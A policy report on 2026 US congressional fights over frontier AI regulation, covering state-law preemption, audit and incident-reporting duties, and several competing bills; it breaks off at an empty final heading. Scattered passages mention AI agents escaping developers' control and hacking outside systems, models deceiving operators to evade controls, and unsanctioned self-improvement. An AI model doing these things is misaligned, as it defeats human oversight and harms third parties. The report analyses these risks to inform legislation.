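The draft's safety rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), each would have to publish a framework explaining how it tests whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of the model's weights and the risks of using the model inside the company, such as the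 model evading human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Under the draft, developers would report serious incidents to the government, and independent auditors would regularly check whether the developers' precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the auditors and write rules for their work. CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Cruz had tried to strike from Cantwell's bill in 2024. The draft would establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year, and move it out of NIST so that it could act as a regulator.

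In return, the draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could keep laws that apply to everyone and laws on how people deploy or use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. The draft would also preempt a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content.

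The House's ten-year moratorium had offered no federal duties in return for blocking state laws, but Obernolte now accepted audits, fines and a regulator in exchange for three years of preemption covering a narrower set of laws. Two defeats had shown that Republicans couldn't pass preemption by themselves, and Mythos had made the dangers of frontier models harder to dismiss. These terms would give Cruz the preemption he wanted, but with the kind of regulation he had objected to a year earlier, when he called standards a "code word for regulations".

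### Whether the federal duties were worth the price

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He argued for the federal duties by first pointing to the limits of state government. Illinois's bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but gives no agency explicit power to define them. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being easy on their clients. Under the House draft, CAISI would write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum standards for audits, and could revoke an auditor's license.

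Bullock also argued that only the federal government could handle a serious AI emergency, and that it needs years to build the expertise. An agency that starts with fairly simple tasks, such as checking safety reports, would be better prepared for harder ones. This is a strong argument if the agency does its job. Bullock admitted that it might not, since it would report to Lutnick, who had shown little interest in AI safety.

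The draft did not clearly require developers to fix precautions that an auditor found inadequate. Its whistleblower section protected only people who report violations of federal law, a narrower group than Grassley's bill would cover. Trahan's office told critics it might change both provisions.

Bullock objected mainly to the preemption clause, because nobody could say how many laws it covered. No federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating" to override state law. It is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected to the subject. But courts often look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do.

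By the same logic, the draft could override a state chatbot law if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thought this might affect children's chatbot laws such as Idaho's. He was nearly certain that the draft would override parts of the Texas AI law that Governor Abbott had signed, including its ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Cruz's 2025 moratorium had raised similar fears about child safety laws, and Obernolte and Trahan had not solved the problem.

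The clause would also block laws that states had not yet written. Bullock saw SB 53 and the RAISE Act as first steps, and expected states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. States have found it much easier to pass such laws than Congress has, so blocking state laws could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. The three-year limit reduces this danger, but AI can change a lot in three years, and companies would have a strong incentive to ask Congress for an extension.

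Other critics were less interested in a trade. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from both labor groups and industry.

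Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, since the federal versions would be stronger. Safety groups objected because the clause might also cover other state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers only in those three areas. It would expressly preserve protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. In November 2026, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan went further and proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would protect the state laws that safety groups cared about most, but companies would again face different rules in different states, the problem Cruz had wanted preemption to solve.

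## Cruz's negotiations on a catastrophic-risk bill, April to October 2026

In September 2026, Cruz said publicly that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, a subject his five-pillar framework had left out a year earlier. He was negotiating with Majority Leader Thune and with Amy Klobuchar, his partner on the Take It Down Act. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled and no text had been published. Cruz had also blocked two AI bills by other senators by objecting on the Senate floor.

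### What changed between April and September

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed many members of Congress. Hawley said they needed to legislate, but Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described Trump and Cruz as content to let AI companies police themselves.

In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary program for the government to review frontier models before release. The same month, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

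Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration in August to complain that its oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Democrats were still asking for answers in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

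These interventions made it harder to argue that the federal government should leave frontier models alone, because it was already influencing which ones companies could offer. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

Over the summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into outside computer systems. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world on September 14, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

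### The markup Cruz cancelled

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Cruz had scheduled an AI markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Meanwhile, Blackburn was promoting a large package that combined preemption with children's online safety and her own bill on deepfakes. She and Cruz met Trump at the White House on July 20 to discuss it. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted only 33 days left in the year on which both chambers planned to work. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that summer that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. He was probably right about the votes, but he was arguing against a package that included preemption.

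Preemption had already lost momentum by June, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The article also said that Altman had visited Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss OpenAI's recommendations, which included mandatory review of models. A year earlier, Altman had told Cruz's committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The two positions are compatible, because a government can review a model without having to approve it. But Cruz could no longer say that the industry simply opposed federal involvement before release.

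### What the negotiators said publicly

Aides told Roll Call that the three senators' bill built on legislation about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had got through the Commerce Committee in 2024. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, written after the May 2025 hearing, described the 2024 bill as creating a certification regime and portrayed Cruz as opposed to all such measures.

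*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the new bill largely to Coxon's resignation. The resignation probably did more to speed up the bill than to start it, because companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft within days of his warning, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's unnamed sources called it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week.

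Cruz himself said little about the bill. In a post on X, he described it as covering catastrophic dangers from "biological or nuclear threats". That scope is narrower than that of the frontier-risk bills from Hawley and others, which also covered loss of control and attacks on infrastructure.

Klobuchar said the bill was about the greatest risks posed by AI models, and that developers should have to work with government experts to test the models. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. Neither said publicly that the bill would cover only biological and nuclear weapons.

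### What unnamed sources said

Most of the known details come from congressional aides and lobbyists whom Reuters did not name. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gave the first account on September 11, and Rozen's second article added more three days later. The senators were still debating all of these terms, so a final bill could have looked quite different.

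| Part of the bill | What unnamed sources told Reuters | What a negotiator said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "Catastrophic risks" (one Senate aide) | Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats |
| Duty of care | Developers would have to design products with the goal of preventing those risks (two Senate aides) | None reported |
| Testing | The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors (a Senate aide and a lobbyist) | Klobuchar wanted developers to test models with government experts |
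| Blocking a release | The government could block some models it judged unsafe, with a role for federal courts (a Senate aide and a lobbyist) | Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges" |
| State laws | States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks (a Senate aide and another lobbyist) | Cruz later said federal standards must address the "patchwork" |

Cruz's later remarks support the unnamed sources' account of the role for courts and the override of state laws. He does not seem to have publicly endorsed the duty of care or the commerce secretary's powers, which would have been the largest departures from his earlier views.

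### How the duty of care would work

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It normally works through lawsuits, which come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The reported bill would let the government act earlier. Suppose a developer was about to release a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. The commerce secretary could ask the company to show its precautions and send auditors to test the model. If the results were bad, the government could try to stop the release, and a federal court could review the matter.

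Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Courts often judge reasonableness partly by what others in the same business do, and only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their existing practices could define the standard. A law could avoid that by having an agency write specific requirements, but those would be the kind of federal technical standards that Cruz had long distrusted.

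It was also unclear whether the secretary could block a model by order or would first need a judge's permission. An order that took effect at once would probably keep the model off the market while the company challenged it in court. If the secretary needed a judge's permission, the company might be able to release the model while the case was pending, and a later ruling would do little good if the company had already published the model's weights.

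In either case, the default would differ from the prior approval that Cruz attacked at his 2025 hearing, which makes a company wait for the government's permission to release a model. Under the reported terms, a company could apparently release a model unless the government stepped in. A limited power to block models is therefore more consistent with his earlier position than it first appears.

The override of state laws reportedly covered "certain risks posed by AI models", which sounds narrower than the three-year preemption in the House's Great American AI Act. It would probably still have applied to at least parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both laws deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

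### Companies, safety groups and Cantwell

OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in early September that Congress should favor "meaningful action over policy perfection". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were more skeptical and worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

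Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks its systems posed, but opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions (court orders to stop a company from doing something). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, summarizing a Punchbowl News report based on unnamed sources, says these disagreements put a nearly finished deal on hold. This is weak evidence that one company held up the bill, but it suggests that the dispute went beyond preemption.

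Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not one of the negotiators, though she had given them feedback. She did not oppose a federal law in principle. In March she had said she was committed to developing a national standard (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). On September 9 she raised concerns on X about the talks (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

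Cantwell mainly objected to light-touch regulation and to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a floor speech on September 15, she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people". So she had left room for a deal on preemption, but it would have to include more than a general duty of care.

Safety groups took a firmer position. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted a September 16 letter from 20 organizations and five individuals to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

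The coalition wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. A duty of care alone would not meet that demand, because companies would be the first to decide which precautions were reasonable. The groups also wanted mandatory, independent audits. The reported draft's government auditors might have met this demand if the secretary were required to use them, but Rozen's sources said only that the secretary could.

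The coalition asked Congress to set a federal minimum that state laws could exceed, and warned against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". This conflicted with what Cruz wanted. The coalition called its demands the minimum for any federal framework, so many of the groups that had spent years asking for a catastrophic-risk law would probably have opposed a bill that traded preemption for a duty of care.

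Some progressives wanted far more. Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed certifying new models and creating a federal agency. The Klobuchar talks were more moderate, which may be why Gold's sources rated their chances highest.

### Why the talks stalled

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait until the lame-duck session.

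Cruz needed Democratic votes on the Senate floor, even if he didn't need them in his committee. Klobuchar could have brought some, but probably fewer if Cantwell and the safety groups opposed the bill.

Trump was another obstacle. On September 14 he said that existing law already gave the government enough power over AI companies, which suggested to Rozen that Trump wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. The next day, Thune called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would make any progress.

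Cruz controlled the committee's agenda, Thune had the most influence over the floor schedule, and both said they wanted a bill, so scheduling power can't explain this failure. Cruz may have been less eager than he sounded, but even a committed chair would have had to find terms that both Democrats and Trump could accept.

### Warner's bill and the White House accord

Later on September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, without a committee vote. He had planned to make the request five days earlier, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). The bill did not yet have a number.

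The bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

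Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. It was narrower than the package of AI proposals he had announced in July, which also dealt with jobs and data centers, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* (2026). But parts of it were stricter than the Secure AI Development Act, the safety bill in that package.

The July bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's system for reporting safety incidents would have been voluntary, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). The September bill more than doubled the time for government access and made incident reports mandatory.

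Warner's bill set a longer ordinary deadline for reporting an incident than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. But it went further than those states' laws by giving the government access to models before their public release. If Congress replaced the state laws with his bill, it would therefore strengthen some protections and weaken others.

Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, asked whether the Senate could trust companies about to go public to put safety ahead of their share price. In May 2025, Schatz had assured Altman he didn't think any Democrat was proposing European-style approval before release. Warner's bill required access, not approval, but its 45-day rule still shows how far some Democrats had moved since then.

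Cruz objected, which stopped the bill. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He gave several reasons for objecting to Warner's:

- **Power:** It would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges".
- **State laws:** Any federal standards for advanced AI "must also address" the growing number of different state laws.
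- **China:** He described AI development as an economic and ideological race.
- **Process:** Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and a serious bill needed to involve both sides.

The process argument was reasonable, because unanimous consent suits bills that senators have already examined, and this one would have created a new regulator without a markup. But Cruz's own draft was also secret, at least officially, and he had not used his committee to examine the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill in the year since its referral.

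Cruz's concern about concentrated power is in tension with the SANDBOX Act, which would let a White House office overrule other agencies. It is unclear how far courts could review those decisions. He wanted judges to check officials who restricted AI companies but had been less careful about checks on officials who exempted those companies from rules.

While the Senate was dealing with Warner's request, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Later that day, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed specific steps, and said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

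The accord was voluntary, and it gave opponents of legislation a reason to wait. Speaker Johnson praised the companies' internal controls and their plans for outside review but did not commit to writing a bill. When a reporter asked Trump why the companies should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Hawley disagreed and, in an op-ed published the same day, cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before deployment.

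Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but did not expect Congress to return until after the November 3 election, according to Belmore. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

### Blackburn's deepfake bill

The next day, Blackburn asked for unanimous consent to pass her NO FAKES Act, which would give every American a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Cruz objected again, arguing that it might restrict free speech, such as satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that Trump often shares. He offered to keep working with her on the bill.

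Blackburn replied that the bill targeted scams that would clearly be illegal offline and did not threaten free speech. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer, though that vote did not commit him to supporting its final text.

This bill had also gone through the process that Warner's had skipped. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and cosponsor, said it had already had hearings, technical reviews and markups, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz's objection was therefore closer to his long-standing worry about government control of speech than to a concern about haste. He had also raised that worry against AI safety policies in 2024.

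Cruz defended his record by pointing to the Take It Down Act, the only major AI bill that had become law in that Congress. The act was fair evidence that he could pass narrow bills.

### Cantwell's framework

On October 7, Cantwell published a six-point framework for AI legislation. It had no bill text, but a Democratic committee aide said it could develop into more than one bipartisan bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Roll Call wrote that the framework could guide the committee's work if Democrats won the Senate and Cantwell became chair again.

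Cantwell would have NIST set safety standards for frontier models. The standards would address open-source models and catastrophic risks such as loss of control and AI agents escaping their testing environments. The government would update the standards as the risks changed. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer scrutiny.

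Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers followed the standards. The aide said government experts could test whether a model helps design a biological or nuclear weapon, because that takes national security knowledge, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including when a model unsafely improves itself or other models without human instruction. Cantwell left the penalties open, though the aide said they could be civil or criminal.

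| | Reported Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune terms | Warner's September bill | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety requirement | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Follow a new board's technical standards | Follow NIST's standards |
| Testing | Government auditors, at the commerce secretary's choice | Board gets access at least 45 days before release | Continuous testing by government and outside groups |
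| Incident reports | None reported | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat | Required, with no deadline yet |
| State laws | Overridden on certain risks | Not addressed to Cruz's satisfaction | Cantwell opposed an override if the federal standard was too weak |

Cantwell's position changed during the year. She had earlier cosponsored a bill by Todd Young that would put NIST's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, but her October framework would make testing mandatory. This moved her further from Cruz just as he was showing more interest in catastrophic risk.

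### Whether Cruz changed his position

There is good evidence that Cruz changed his mind about whether Congress should legislate on catastrophic risk. In 2024 he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and tried to remove the AI Safety Institute from Cantwell's bill. That December, Axios reported that he was among a few Republicans keeping several AI measures out of must-pass legislation (*Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024). In 2025 he called technical standards a "code word for regulations".

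By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill on biological and nuclear risks and saying Congress should get federal standards for advanced AI right, while Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. If the unnamed sources were correct, Cruz was also willing to discuss imposing a legal duty on developers and letting the government block their models, both of which would be hard to reconcile with relying on existing law.

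The other reading is that Cruz had only found a better way to get preemption. After two failed attempts in 2025, he knew that Democrats would not override state laws without a concession, and a safety bill gave him one to offer. His objection to Warner's bill fits this reading, because he said federal standards "must" deal with state laws. He also kept the publicly stated scope of his own bill narrow and wanted courts to limit the Commerce Department's power.

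Even the reported power to block models had some basis in Cruz's earlier views. He had told the committee in 2024 that it could pass "incremental and targeted" AI legislation. A bill that addressed a few severe dangers, allowed models to be released by default, and let judges restrain the government could fit that description.

The incidents and warnings of 2026 probably also affected Cruz, or at least convinced him that Congress would not pass an AI law that ignored them. Preemption alone doesn't explain what he did. In July he argued against Blackburn's package, which included preemption, because he thought it could not pass. He could also have pursued preemption with more protections for children and creators, as the White House recommended, without addressing catastrophic risk.

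Cruz most likely accepted the need for some federal safety duty but would support one only if it preempted state laws. A clear test of this would have been a safety bill that left state laws in place but was otherwise acceptable to him. Warner's bill was not a clear test because Cruz also objected to its new board and the rush to pass it.

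## The change of Senate majority and the dispute over which committee handles AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will take control and gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Cruz's chairmanship will end after two years. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote in a letter published on November 19 that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of them is in Texas, Cruz's state, where the party had not won a Senate race in decades.

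More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). But the poll question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

### What Cruz can do from the minority

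Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, is the likely next chair. Cruz could return to his old post as ranking member. If the committee keeps its 28 seats and the Senate splits 56–44, Democrats would probably get about 16 seats on the committee. Cantwell could then win a vote without Republican support even if one Democrat defected.

The SANDBOX Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill will expire with the old Congress. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Cantwell would then decide whether either gets a hearing. She was skeptical of the sandbox in September 2025, so Cruz's waivers are unlikely to become law except as part of a larger deal.

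Cruz can still object to unanimous consent, as he did against Warner and Blackburn in September, and he could help sustain a filibuster. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on an AI safety bill.

At least four Republicans have shown some interest. Hawley wants mandatory testing, and Young has sponsored bills to put the government's AI testing center into law. Jerry Moran of Kansas cosponsored a 2024 bill for an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Thune said in September that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But only Hawley has pressed for anything as strict as the bills Democrats now favor, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican votes in the Senate.

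These numbers also change the bargaining over preemption. While Cruz was chair, he needed at least seven Democrats to override state laws. In 2027, Democrats will need Republican votes for safety rules, and preemption is the obvious thing to ask for in return. Cruz could lead that negotiation, but Democrats could bypass him if four other Republicans asked for less. His position would be much stronger if Trump refused to sign a bill without preemption.

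### The proposal for a select committee

Some Democrats wanted to change the committee system as well as the chairs. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

After the election, Hickenlooper revived the idea of a select committee on AI. In a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to become majority leader, he asked them to consider a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress.

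The effect of a select committee would depend on the resolution that created it. The Senate has two quite different models:

- **The Special Committee on Aging** holds hearings and investigates, but it cannot send bills to the floor. An AI committee like this would give the subject more attention, while a testing bill would still go to Commerce.
- **The Select Committee on Intelligence**, created in 1976, handles legislation in its field. The Senate reserves some of its seats for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, and standing committees can ask to review bills that touch their subjects.

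Hickenlooper wrote that the new panel could "complement" the existing committees, which sounds more like the first model. He did not say whether the panel should be able to write bills.

Existing chairs would have more reason to resist the second model, because a committee with full power over AI could take model testing from Commerce, chip exports from Banking and developer liability from Judiciary. Cantwell, who published her own AI framework in October, would lose much of the subject just as she regained the chair. Other chairs could reasonably argue that their staff already know the relevant law, and that a new committee would spend its first months hiring.

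Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a different plan, which *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) described on November 23. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members, along with stronger oversight by the existing committees. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until lawmakers defunded it in 1995.

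Most joint committees cannot report bills. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nuclear legislation from 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1977. It gave Congress expertise in a dangerous technology, but critics thought it had grown too close to the industry it oversaw. An AI committee could develop the same problem, especially if its members depended on a few companies for technical information.

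Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, which suggests he would rather use the existing committees. At that point, 16 Democratic senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, while about 31 had not clearly taken a side.

Hickok and Rotenberg were more concerned about openness than about which committee did the work. In 2023, Schumer organized much of the Senate's discussion of AI in off-the-record meetings, and they called this a consequential mistake. A select committee would not fix that unless it held its hearings in public.

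Republicans could also obstruct the creation of a select committee. Senators can normally debate the resolution that creates one, so its supporters might need 60 votes to end debate unless the parties reach an agreement.

Luján and Hickenlooper both serve on the Commerce Committee, so they were asking the Senate to share their own committee's subject. That is good evidence that senators think jurisdiction matters. Frustration with Cruz could explain Luján's call, but Hickenlooper made his after Democrats had won control of Commerce. He complained that the Senate was acting too slowly, and a friendlier chair would only partly solve that if AI bills were still split among half a dozen committees.

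Still, most of Hickenlooper's letter was about policy and the majority leader, who he thought would play an "outsized role". He did not treat jurisdiction as the main obstacle. He also had reason to ask for more than he expected to get, because he was seeking commitments from two rivals who wanted his vote.

### Three bills with a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals to regulate frontier models. Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three for Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government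 block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
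| First committee it would probably face | House Energy and Commerce, and House Science | Senate Commerce | House Energy and Commerce, with others |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, says that under the July version a new under secretary of commerce would have licensed the independent organizations and collected reports of "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for the companies' safety frameworks. So the regulator would mostly have checked whether companies managed their risks properly, without deciding how safe a model had to be.

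Schiff's bill goes much further because it would require approval before release, a requirement that Cruz and Altman attacked in May 2025. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That approach has combined voluntary reviews with sudden interventions, such as the one against Anthropic in June. A licensing law could therefore give companies clearer rules than they have now, although it would be harder for a later president to drop.

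The SAFE AI Act is the strictest overall. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, which matters because an AI agent can escape or cause damage during testing. The commerce secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. For example, if a company's agent broke into another firm's network, the victim could presumably seek damages even if nobody had told the agent to do it.

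It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen had both raised the idea of banning this kind of recursive self-improvement.

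The drawback is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it was signed. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, those provisions would start on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost from the start, but would have to do so without the law's evaluations until the rest of it took effect.

All three proposals would also give new powers to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which Democrats are preparing to investigate. On November 23, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, promised an inquiry into Nvidia, Lutnick and the department, according to Hendrix and Jackson. Democrats may want tighter limits on the secretary's discretion. Cruz also wanted such limits when he objected to Warner's bill, though for different reasons.

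### Which committees the bills would face

Unlike the Senate, the House often sends one bill to several committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July version, H.R. 9925, went to both Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee. The SAFE AI Act would probably go to the same two committees, and its liability rules could also send it to the House Judiciary Committee. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer said that the sponsors were seeking advice "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". Consulting the committees before introducing a bill makes it less likely that one of them will stall it later.

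The Senate would most likely refer all three to Commerce. In a close precedent, Commerce received the 2024 bill that Moran cosponsored with Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, according to the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024). The July FRONTIER Act described its subject as AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which fits the committee's jurisdiction. If a sponsor made liability the longest part of the SAFE AI Act, the Senate might send it to Judiciary instead.

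Schiff introduced his bill while Cruz was still chair, a month before it would expire. It had no realistic chance of passing by then, so he was probably setting out his position for January, when Cantwell could take it up. Her October framework also called for mandatory testing and federal standards, but she had not proposed licensing every advanced model.

### The retreat from preemption

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In June, Trahan and Obernolte wanted a three-year override, and their narrower July bill still aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

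Trahan lost a Republican partner, at least for now, by revising her bill. Obernolte sponsored the July version but has not formally joined the new one, though she said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act does have a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who praised it for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Her support shows that Republicans do not all share Cruz's view of state laws, but one House member's support does not give the bill the four senators it would need.

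The new proposals leave states free to go further, which was one of the main demands that ARI and other groups made in September. They omit the preemption that Cruz said any federal standards must include. Democrats may have left preemption out partly so that they could offer it later in exchange for Republican votes. But safety groups that now expect to keep the state laws would probably fight that trade harder than they did in June.

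### The last weeks of Cruz's chairmanship

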